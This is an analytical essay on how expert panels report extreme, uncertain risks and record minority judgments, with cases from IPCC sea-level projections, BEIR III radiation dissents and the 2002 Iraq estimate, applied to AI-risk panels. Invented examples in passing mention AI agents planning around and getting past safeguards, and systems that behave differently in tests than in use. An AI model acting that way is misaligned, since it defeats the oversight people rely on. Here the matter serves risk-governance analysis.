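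In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then sped up. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce either event.

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. A column heading described this as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the full chapter, the scientists estimated that faster ice discharge could add up to 0.17 metres, raising the top of the range to about 0.76 metres. But they presented this as an illustration and left it out of the totals, according to a figure caption in IPCC (2007). They also wrote in the summary that they could not exclude larger values.

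The scientists had just learned that ice could move faster than their models allowed, so they were less certain. Yet the published range was narrower than the one in the 2001 report, and its upper end was lower. A coastal planner who compared only the two tables would have concluded that the danger had decreased.

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews with people involved in the decision. According to the extracts in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, none of them mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The new observations had undermined the old estimate, and the scientists could not agree on another. New writing teams and a new chapter structure made the job harder. But other IPCC teams had published wide ranges where consensus was limited, such as on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide,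 so IPCC practice did not force the sea-level team to leave a gap.

Oppenheimer and his co-authors complained in 2007 that the IPCC's focus on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then stuck in policymakers' minds. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group behind the IPCC's report, replied with colleagues in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) that the article made several misleading statements, and they pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that readers notice a number in a table and often ignore the words that qualify it, and that people were already quoting 59 cm as the maximum sea-level rise without qualification.

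The IPCC's next report, in 2013, was close to a test, because this time the scientists put a caveat in the table itself that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre to sea-level rise. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 figures and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. Four of the five tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason. All five also misread the "likely" range. The IPCC's scientists meant that the true value had about a 66% chance of falling inside it, but four assessments put the chance at 90%, and the fifth put it anywhere from 66% to 100%. Five assessments are a small sample, but the professionals who wrote them did worse than Solomon's side of the argument would predict.

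Meanwhile, other scientists had turned to expert elicitation for the processes that models could not capture. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published one such study in 2013. Critics proposed a different way of combining the experts' judgments, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended and extended the work in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces the questions from a later elicitation. Each expert gave low, middle and high values for how much snowfall, meltwater and ice discharge from each ice sheet would change the sea level in a world 5°C warmer by 2100. The analysts weighted the experts by their answers to test questions, as in Cooke's method.

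The IPCC used this later elicitation in its 2021 report, along with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse once the ice shelves in front of them are gone. It published two sets of projections. The first covered only processes it could project with at least medium confidence. The second added the elicitation and the cliff model, and the IPCC labelled it "low confidence". Both sets appeared in the chapter's main tables and figures, so that users would not miss the second as they had missed the earlier caveat. In the summary for governments, the IPCC drew the high path as a dashed curve. It also wrote that a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out" (quoted in RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*). Two metres is more than three times the top of the 2007 range.

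The Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* explains that nobody can yet quantify the chance of a rise above the likely range, because researchers understand some of the key ice processes poorly. Even so, planners can now see a figure for the part of sea level rise that nobody could model well.

The IPCC's name for this high path, a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, is less successful. The term covers outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known", but most readers will assume it is low. Kopp and co-authors, several of whom worked on the 2021 sea-level chapter, write that for ice sheets the important part of the definition is "not well known". They also say that researchers still have to find out whether the new presentation leads to better planning.

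### Scales for likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors follow a set of instructions from 2010, written after an outside review of the organisation. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The likelihood scale assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms:

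| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate confidence from "very low" to "very high", without percentages. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high, then judge how far the two together support the finding. They should normally state a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. When nobody understands the process well, they should describe the evidence and agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on and which indicators to watch.

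An author who followed this advice on AI catastrophe would write only "limited evidence, low agreement". That is accurate, but it gives a minister no idea of the size of the risk. The same instructions encourage authors to report the tails, with numbers where possible. The 2021 sea-level team met both demands by printing percentiles for its low-confidence projections without a likelihood term.

The bottom of the likelihood scale is also too coarse for extreme risks. A panel that used this scale for AI could accurately call a risk "exceptionally unlikely" whether its probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, the expected number of deaths is one million at the first probability and 0.1 at the second.

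The IPCC has been slow to revise the scales. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the IPCC had not updated them since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently and that the differences between them were unclear. Experts could review the first draft of the next physical science report from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

Readers misunderstand the likelihood words even when authors use them correctly. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have shown people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each sentence conveys. Their paper *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People's answers were too close to 50%. Fordham University reported that most participants answered around 70% for a sentence that called more frequent heatwaves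 "very likely", which means at least 90%.

Printing the numbers beside the words helped most with the most extreme terms, where it doubled the share of correct readings. Even then, only about 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma in SciDev.Net. Budescu suggested to them that people's own opinions about the climate had influenced their answers. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print a range beside each word and let authors narrow it when the data allow, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

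The same pull towards 50% makes risks at the low end of the scale sound more likely than the authors mean. It also makes it harder to tell 10% from 0.1%, the distinction that matters most for an extreme risk.

The choice of word can also change what readers think of the science. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared the IPCC's preferred "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 481 people in Britain took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20%. The rest of their answers differed sharply:

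| | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a rise outside the range of every model | 60% | 11% |

In another experiment, "10–33% probability" on its own had much the same effect as "a small probability". Readers thought about how the event might happen and assumed that more scientists agreed. The wording made no difference to how worried they were. But in a later experiment with 873 people in Britain, a temperature forecast caused more concern about climate change when its wording was positive, such as "small possibility", than when it was negative. If a panel writes "there is a small probability (1–5%)" instead of "it is very unlikely", readers may think that more scientists agree, but they may also worry more.

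### The chance that the argument is wrong

As in the earlier example of the stranger's coin, a small doubt about a model can matter more than the very low risk it gives. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

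P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a model puts the risk of some AI catastrophe at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and that the risk would be 5% in that case:

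P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The result is about 1 in 2,000, some 500 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Checking whether the model is right could therefore change the total far more than making the model more precise would.

Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

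To help reviewers find the weak point, they split an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99.5% given the theory, and the calculations 99.6%, the chance that the whole argument holds is:

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.996 ≈ 0.99

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a figure that low. The physicist may well have been right that the collider was safe, but the figure was the result of an argument and took almost no account of the chance that the argument was flawed.

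A flaw in the argument for a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher. But an estimate of one in a million can barely fall and could rise a great deal, so allowing for a flaw tends to raise it. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If someone's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 99%, but there is a 10% chance the argument is flawed, and they would put the risk at 20% if it were, their overall estimate falls to 91%.

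A harder objection is that the added terms are themselves guesses. With the model's estimate and the 1% chance of a flaw held fixed, the total depends almost entirely on a number for which there are no data:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |

Leaving the terms out is also a guess, because publishing "one in a million" as the risk assumes that the chance of a flaw makes no difference. The record of retractions and arithmetic errors is strong evidence against that assumption. This justifies including the second term but not any particular value for it, and Ord and colleagues concede that the risk if the argument is flawed is usually the harder quantity to judge. A panel that uses the formula should therefore print every input, so that a reader who thinks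 5% is absurd can put in another figure.

It can also reduce the second term by finding a separate argument for the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example drops from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170,000. But two safety cases are not independent if both assume that an AI system behaves the same way in use as in tests, because that assumption, if false, would invalidate both.

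The formula matters less for AI than its supporters sometimes suggest, because most published estimates are not tiny. A 1% chance of a flaw barely changes an estimate of 5% or 20%. The formula does matter for the estimates of forecasters in the 2022 tournament who put the chance of extinction from AI below one in a million, and for any company that claims a similarly small risk for a new model.

Taking small probabilities seriously also invites an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If a large enough claimed disaster outweighs any improbability, someone could justify forbidding almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is not relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This answers people who think 5% is too small to matter, but not people who think the 5% estimate is wrong, since claimed probabilities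 can be inflated just as claimed disasters can.

### Five ways to describe the tail

A panel can write about the same extreme risk in several forms. These invented examples concern AI-assisted attacks before 2040:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Upper percentile | There is a 5% chance that such attacks kill more than 200,000 people. |
| Bounds | The chance that they kill more than a million people is between 0.1% and 4%. |
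| Conditional estimates | That chance is 0.2% if safeguards keep pace with AI capabilities and 4% if they do not. |
| Described path | A small group uses a stolen model to design a pathogen, orders the parts from several suppliers and releases it in an airport. |
| Observations | We would raise the estimate if novices succeeded at the hardest laboratory steps with AI help, and lower it if every DNA supplier screened its orders. |

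An upper percentile suits someone choosing a level of protection. California's 2017 sea-level assessment gave the 95th and 99.5th percentiles and, separately, an extreme scenario without an assigned probability. The state's guidance then recommended the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion and the extreme scenario for those with extremely high risk aversion. The IPCC first offered similar advice in 2019, suggesting that people planning critical infrastructure look above the likely range.

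A percentile does not show how bad the outcomes beyond it could be. Suppose experts put the median sea-level rise at 1 metre and the 95th percentile at 2 metres. If an analyst fits a bell curve to those two numbers, the chance of more than 3 metres is about 1 in 2,000. With a curve that has a longer upper tail (a lognormal), it is about 1 in 220. The experts' estimates fit both curves equally well. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* found this problem in real judgments about Antarctica, where the tail results depended considerably on how the analysts interpreted the experts' answers.

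Anyone who wants a calmer or more frightening report can also choose a percentile that produces one. Readers can easily confuse a percentile of outcomes with a percentile of opinion. In the earlier example of ten experts, the highest answer, 50%, was one person's view of how likely a catastrophe is, not how bad it would be.

Bounds show how far apart the competing models are. For sea-level rise, the IPCC's 2021 team used a probability box, which takes the lowest and highest value that any of the models gives for each percentile. If one model's central range (from its 17th to its 83rd percentile) is 0.6 to 1.0 metres and another's is 0.7 to 1.6, the box runs from 0.6 to 1.6. Under either model, the true value has at least a 66% chance of falling inside the box, and a planner can see from its width how much the estimate depends on the choice of model. But a company will quote the lower end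 of such a range and a campaigner will quote the upper end, and a committee can always avoid an argument by making the range wider.

Maryland's scientists worried that readers might give low-confidence results the same weight as better-supported ones. An early draft of their assessment listed both in the same table, so they moved the low-confidence results to the text. The IPCC did the opposite in 2021 because it had seen readers overlook results that were mentioned only in a caveat. For extreme risks, the IPCC's choice looks better, because planners have to notice a number to use it, and they can still discount it if it carries a clear warning.

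Conditional estimates are the best form when experts disagree about a single identifiable assumption. Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* that adding ice-cliff collapse could significantly raise sea-level projections for high emissions after 2050. The ranges no longer overlap by 2300, when the 2021 report gives 9.5 to 16.2 metres under very high emissions with cliff collapse and 1.7 to 6.3 metres from the other methods. A figure of 8 metres, roughly halfway between the ranges, would fit neither theory. Printing both results, as UNSCEAR did for its two assumptions about leukaemia in 1958, shows governments which question is worth funding research to answer.

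People usually misuse these results by quoting one without its condition. The 2-metre figure for 2100 is already quoted this way, though it assumes both very high emissions and rapid ice loss, and Kopp and colleagues note that current policies lead to emissions well below that level. A panel can make the condition harder to omit by putting it in the same sentence as the number, and by stating how likely it thinks the condition is or that it has no view.

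When a report describes how an extreme outcome could happen, officials can see where they could intervene. The IPCC's high sea-level storyline combines strong warming, the early loss of Antarctic ice shelves, collapsing ice cliffs and faster melting in Greenland, all of which scientists can monitor. In the invented attack above, a regulator could act on the theft of the model, the orders to suppliers or airport screening. But a detailed story can mislead, because it is more convincing than a vague one even though each extra step makes it less likely.

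Stories can also be made more alarming without limit. "Cannot be ruled out" is true of a 2-metre sea-level rise by 2100, but someone could say the same of 10 metres without further evidence. The IPCC's wording is acceptable because it comes with a quantity, a date and an emissions level. It should also be possible to lower high-end scenarios. The US government lowered its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 metres in 2017 to 2.0 metres in 2022, after the IPCC's new assessment. An AI panel cannot set a limit in the same way, because no outcome is worse than extinction. It could instead limit the time or the probability. For example, if true, it could state that no member sees a route to extinction before the next annual report, or that none puts the risk by 2040 above a certain figure.

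A list of observations helps a government that can afford to wait but needs to know when to stop waiting. The 2021 report did this for coasts by showing when the sea might pass milestones from 0.5 to 2 metres, so that a city could plan its next flood barrier around a height instead of a year. For AI, the panel would have to state how much each observation should matter. Suppose it puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2%, and expects to see a certain warning sign in 60% of the cases that lead to catastrophe and in 20% of those that do not:

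risk if the sign appears = (0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 5.8%

risk if it does not = (0.02 × 0.4) ÷ (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.8) ≈ 1.0%

If the appearance of a sign would raise the estimate, its absence has to lower it, as with the cruxes in the 2023 debate. A list on which every possible result justifies more alarm, or every possible result justifies more reassurance, is propaganda. The panel should publish its list of signs before the results come in. Otherwise, after an incident, anyone can claim to have been waiting for that sign, and a company can explain why it never counted. Companies may also train their models to pass the listed tests, so some of the observations should come from incidents in ordinary use.

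## Recording minority judgments

A minority judgment is a reasoned conclusion that some panel members hold but the panel as a whole does not adopt. For example, one scientist may suspect that an ice sheet could collapse and raise the sea by 2 metres. Her colleagues can print her estimate in a table, but a coastal planner can't learn from the number alone why she disagrees or what evidence would change her mind. Some committees have let dissenting members write this explanation themselves, while others have asked the majority to write it.

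### Two dissents on radiation risk

On 2 May 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences held a press conference to release a report on low-dose radiation by its BEIR III committee, a predecessor of the BEIR VII committee that disagreed with the French academies in 2005. The chairman, the epidemiologist Edward Radford, presented cancer estimates based mainly on the linear no-threshold model. Another committee member, the radiation physicist Harald Rossi, then told the reporters that the risk was considerably lower and that more and more of his colleagues agreed with him.

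The Academy stopped distributing the report once it learned that a significant number of members thought the cancer section left out part of the committee's range of opinion. Its president, Philip Handler, appointed seven members to rewrite the section. The final version came out in July 1980 as the National Research Council's *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*. Handler defended the delay in a covering letter to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had paid for the study, explaining that the Academy had not wanted to create "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

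The rewritten report gives estimates from three dose-response models, where D is the dose and a and b are constants:

| Model | Added cancer risk | Who favoured it | Use in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | aD | Radford | upper limit |
| Linear-quadratic | aD + bD² | many members | preferred estimate |
| Pure quadratic | bD² | Rossi | lower limit |

The choice of curve matters most at low doses. If the linear and quadratic curves agree at 100 rads (1 Gy), then the harm at 10 rads is a tenth as large under the linear model and a hundredth as large under the quadratic model, a tenfold difference. The committee's estimates for 10 rads differed by about that much. Under the preferred model, a single dose of 10 rads to everyone would raise cancer deaths by 0.5% to 1.4%. On a rounded baseline of 160,000 cancer deaths per million people, that is 800 to 2,240 extra deaths.

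Radford and Rossi refused to endorse the report, and the Academy printed their dissents in it. In his 28-page dissent, Radford complained that the subcommittee on cancer had voted in October 1977 to use the linear model for every cancer except leukaemia, and had never reversed the vote. The subcommittee last met in full in December 1978. The Academy had asked members to comment on the rewritten section by post, and few had answered.

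He objected on scientific grounds that the rewriting group had used leukaemia among the bomb survivors as a guide to the dose-response curve for all other cancers. Leukaemia appears sooner after exposure than solid tumours do, and often involves a visible chromosome abnormality that takes two breaks to produce. This is a reason to expect leukaemia rates to rise with the square of the dose, but it may not apply to solid tumours. "The leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog," he wrote. He also wanted to count cancer cases instead of deaths, because many people survive thyroid and breast cancer.

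In a six-page dissent, Rossi wrote that he found no excess of cancer deaths in Nagasaki below about 300 rads. He attributed the excess at low doses in Hiroshima to neutrons, which the Hiroshima bomb had released in larger numbers. He concluded that gamma rays were less dangerous than any estimate in the report implied, and that neutrons were more dangerous. He also predicted that regulators, out of prudence, would adopt the highest figure the committee printed.

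The physicist Edward Webster wrote a third statement but did not dissent. He accepted the linear-quadratic model but pointed out that the committee had adjusted its constants, which made the preferred estimates about three times higher than the survivor data alone would give. Two other members signed his statement, and one of them added a paragraph. A reader who knew only that most of the committee preferred this model would not have known that its supporters disagreed about the estimates by a factor of three.

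Handler's letter was probably the most useful page for a regulator. In it, he named both dissenters, gave each position in half a sentence, and explained when an agency might use each model. An agency could use the linear estimates if it wanted to be cautious, or the linear-quadratic ones if it wanted the scientists' best judgment. This separated the decision about how cautious to be from the science, as the committee's mandate required.

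Other parts of the arrangement worked less well. The National Research Council listed 21 living committee members but did not say how many preferred each model. The majority did not reply to either dissent, although Rossi wrote that nobody on the committee had given him a substantive reason for rejecting his analysis. The Academy did not review or edit the dissents, which protected the dissenters from censorship but also let a disputed graph into print. Rossi had not adjusted his figures for the survivors' ages and thought that doing so would change little. Radford called age a major correction because the survivors in Nagasaki were younger. A reviewer could have asked for an age-adjusted graph to check how much difference it made.

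Later evidence favoured Radford. The survivors' estimated doses had needed extensive revision, according to the preface to the National Research Council's *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1996), a reprint of the BEIR V report of 1990. With the new doses and more years of data, BEIR V estimated risks three to four times higher than comparable BEIR III figures, and found that the risk of cancers other than leukaemia rose in a straight line with dose. The revision also removed most of the neutrons from the Hiroshima estimates. Because Rossi had published his reasoning, readers could see that it depended on those neutrons and work out how the revision affected it, which they could not have done from a "lower estimate" in a table alone.

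### The IPCC's rule on differing views

The IPCC relies mainly on chapter authors to describe the views they reject. Under its procedures, the IPCC (2013) asks lead authors to point out competing views that have "significant scientific or technical support" and to set out the arguments for them. It adds that describing different and possibly controversial views is especially important when they bear on a policy debate. Its list of authors' duties (IPCC, copy dated 2024) requires them to record views that cannot be reconciled with the consensus but are still scientifically or technically valid.

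A separate rule applies when the governments that approve and accept the reports cannot reach consensus. The IPCC must then explain the differing views and, if someone asks, record them. Scientific differences go into the scientific document, where appropriate, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. That distinction would have helped UNSCEAR in 1958, when it put a proposal to end nuclear tests and a proposal about the cause of contamination into the same kind of footnote.

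Letting chapter authors record minority views has an advantage over the BEIR III arrangement, because a chapter can set a minority view beside the evidence against it. But the authors who have rejected a view also decide whether it is valid enough to mention. A fair author will describe it well, as UNSCEAR did with the adaptive response in 1994, while a tired or irritated one may leave it out without readers noticing.

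The test of "significant support" is also hard to meet for an extreme outcome. Before 2002, the fear of rapid ice loss rested on a few observations and an argument about the shape of the seabed, while the models that left out rapid loss had produced tables of results. Despite the rule, the IPCC published a misleadingly low range in 2007. A warning about a new kind of AI system may have even less published support when it would be most useful.

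The IPCC has sometimes reported disagreement in its summaries. In 2007 it gave a best estimate of 3°C for how much the climate eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. In 2013 it gave only a range, and explained in a footnote to the summary that it could offer no best estimate because lines of evidence did not agree. The footnote is honest and easy to find, but a reader has to go to the chapters to learn which evidence points to more warming and which to less.

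### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

US intelligence agencies write National Intelligence Estimates together, and an agency that rejects a judgment can attach a note with its reasons. They completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes on 1 October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war. Three days later the Central Intelligence Agency released a public version. The government declassified the original's key judgments in July 2003, so anyone can compare them with the public version.

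| Question | Dissent in the classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Had Iraq restarted its nuclear weapons programme? | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" for a comprehensive effort. | "Most analysts" believed Iraq was rebuilding the programme. |
| Why was Iraq buying aluminium tubes? | The Energy Department and the State Department's bureau doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium. | "Some" specialists thought they were probably for conventional weapons. |
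| What were its new drones for? | Air Force intelligence thought they were mainly for reconnaissance. | "Most analysts" believed they were probably for delivering biological weapons. |

The public version hinted at disagreement on all three questions, but by writing only "most" and "some" it left out the most useful fact about the dissenters, their expertise. The Energy Department runs the laboratories where the American government's centrifuge specialists work, and the Air Force has expertise in drones. A reader who learned that the centrifuge specialists doubted the centrifuge claim might have given it much less weight, however many other agencies believed it. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that removing such qualifications had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

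The placement of a dissent mattered even in the classified version. The State Department's intelligence bureau called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but did so in an annex. President George W. Bush repeated the uranium story in his State of the Union address in January 2003. White House officials said in July that neither he nor his national security adviser had read the whole document.

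American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had most likely wanted the tubes for rockets. The dissenters were right about that. But a system for recording dissent can't help when nobody has doubts, and the State Department's bureau had wrongly agreed with the other agencies that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

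### "Broad consensus" on the UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much more limited arrangement for recording minority judgments. Its July report claims a "broad consensus" and expects no member to endorse every point. In it, the members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous".

Readers cannot tell from that disclaimer which findings members dispute, or how many members dispute each one. Suppose the report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejects two. Those 80 objections could fall on 80 different findings, or 20 members could reject each of four findings. The disclaimer would be true either way, and each member would still agree with 98% of the findings. But if one of those four findings was that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes",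 a government would want to know that half the panel rejected it, and whether they thought it too alarming or too mild.

The disclaimer is useful because it lets a specialist in children's rights sign a report that covers semiconductor supply without claiming to have checked that part. The panel could keep it for this purpose and still record disputes on each subject among the members who know it.

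In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to explain how it handles minority positions and what level of agreement it counts as consensus. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The panel does not appear to have published rules on either since. In its September brief, it reported that experts disagree about human extinction, but it attributed the views to "some" and "others" without saying whether either group included its own members.

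Other AI bodies have gone a little further. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* sets out principles for what is now the *International AI Safety Report*. Under these principles, the report should state clearly where experts agree, and where and why the wider expert community disagrees. According to the UK government's summary of the procedures, the report can also note dissenting views if contributors still disagree among themselves. The word "can" leaves that decision to whoever controls the draft, but a dissenting contributor can at least cite the rule.

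The European Union has a scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. In the EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the article on rules of procedure requires the panel to have voting rules but doesn't require it to record minority views, though the panel is free to add that requirement. The panel may also vote by a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time, but it counts members who are busy or haven't read the draft as agreeing, which was Radford's complaint about the comments by post.

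Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested recording dissenting opinions in footnotes to the annual report. A committee of experts would draft the report, and a separate advisory council would review and approve it. The footnotes were reserved for council members, so an expert whose view was rejected during drafting would have needed a sympathetic council member to write one.

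### When agreement carries authority

The philosopher John Beatty studied the masked disagreement on the 1956 genetics panel. He and the political theorist Alfred Moore later argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a panel's conclusion earns authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, rather than from its members' agreement. A minority that has had a fair hearing and still disagrees is evidence that the discussion was serious. A panel that demands unanimity gives members a reason to hide their doubts, and readers can no longer tell real agreement from politeness.

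Panels usually don't separate whether members believe a conclusion from whether they accept it as the group's position. Under the "deliberative acceptance" that Beatty and Moore propose, a member who thinks a conclusion is wrong may still accept it as the group's position because the group heard the objections and reports them honestly. The BEIR III committee came close to this. According to Handler, the committee as a whole agreed that the report treated each model fairly, whichever model each member preferred. Radford and Rossi could not accept even that, so readers learned more from their refusal than they would have from a difference of preference.

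A printed dissent is evidence of good discussion only if the minority is real. A chair could appoint a token sceptic, ignore that person for a year and print a dissent as proof of open debate. A panel could also lack a minority because its organisers excluded everyone who would have formed one. A dissent is better evidence when the majority has answered it in detail, since people cannot easily write a good answer to an argument they never considered.

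Many scientists worry about dissent that damages policy. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and the industry paid for research that made the harm from smoking look unsettled. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) tried to define when such dissent is so harmful that it no longer deserves a hearing. Their conditions are that the research breaks accepted scientific standards, that it protects producers at the public's expense, that producers and the public bear different risks, and that wrongly rejecting the consensus view would probably do serious harm.

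Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody has found criteria that reliably identify bad dissent. Outsiders can rarely establish a scientist's motives, and a scientist paid by a company may still be right. Criteria broad enough to cover every paid doubter also cover honest critics, who then keep quiet. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think much resistance to policy comes from distrust of scientists and conflicts over values, which would remain even if no scientist dissented.

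Their case is especially strong for AI. Some of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are easy to apply, since a developer earns the profits while the public bears much of the risk. But the condition about accepted standards, which best separates a tobacco-funded study from an honest one, means little in a field that has not settled how to assess loss of control. A majority could use it against anyone with an unfamiliar method, including someone who thinks the panel understates the danger. It is safer to print the dissent, showing who supports it and what is wrong with it.

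### False balance and manufactured doubt

False balance misleads people by presenting two views as though experts were evenly divided when nearly all of them hold one. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) found that people who read a news article presenting both sides of the claim that vaccines cause autism became less certain that vaccines were safe. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found in a survey experiment that even modest scientific dissent lowered Americans' support for environmental policy.

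Stating how many experts hold each view may not be enough to show readers how divided a panel is. In experiments by the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016), people saw how many members of an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Even with the exact counts in front of them, those who read the comments were worse at telling the issues on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were split, seemingly because the opposing comments were more vivid than the counts.

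A panel should therefore avoid printing matched pairs of quotations. It can state the finding first, then how many members support it, then the dissent and the majority's reason for not accepting it. The comments in Koehler's study came without such an explanation, so his results don't show whether one would have helped. No experiment has tested this format with officials reading about AI, but a panel could run one cheaply on a draft.

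Readers also need to know how little it means that a dissent exists. Suppose a finding is well supported, but each of 40 members independently has a 5% chance of rejecting it anyway, through a misreading or a private interest. The chance of at least one dissent is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The chance of five or more dissenters is about 5%. One dissenter on a panel of 40 is therefore to be expected, while five would be a sign that something is wrong with the finding or that the dissenters influenced one another. The calculation does not measure the quality of the dissenters' reasons. Radford and Rossi each signed alone, and a rule that ignored lone dissenters would have excluded both.

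Company influence is a realistic worry on the UN panel. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and critics have accused some of those firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. But these members can already press privately for milder wording while the panel drafts. If they had to put an objection in a signed statement, readers could at least judge the argument with the member's company ties in mind.

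The remaining objection is that publishing dissent weakens the message when a government most needs a clear one, and the experiments suggest that it often will. But keeping a dissent out of a report does not keep it from the public, as the Academy found at its own press conference. Reporters then hear the disagreement from an aggrieved member, without a count of how many members agree or a reply from the majority. If most members support a finding for good reasons, the report can make that clear by giving the count, since "36 of 40 members agree" is a stronger message than "broad consensus".

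### Rules for a dissent

An AI panel could fit most of what a reader needs into a few lines of its summary. This invented entry shows how:

> Of the panel's 40 members, 29 think current safeguards would probably fail against an AI agent able to plan around them. Seven disagree, because most known failures come from tests in which companies had turned some safeguards off. The majority replies that agents in ordinary use have also got past safeguards. Four took no position. Two of the seven dissenters work for AI developers.

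The entry would refer readers to a statement written by the dissenters. Any member should have the right to write one without the chair's permission, but it should be short, perhaps 500 words, with technical detail in an annex. Radford's 28 pages contain a good argument, but hardly any minister would have finished reading them. Dissenters should identify the sentence they reject, give their reason, and say what evidence would change their minds. Limiting each member to two statements per report would make members choose the disputes that matter and keep the summary readable.

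The majority should see the minority's statement before publication and have to answer it at similar length. Members of the majority may discover that they can't answer it, and change the finding. They may also find a mistake in the statement, so the secretariat should let a statistician who took no part in the dispute check both sides' calculations. The statistician could require corrections to arithmetic but not to conclusions. That would have dealt with Rossi's graph without letting the Academy edit his opinion.

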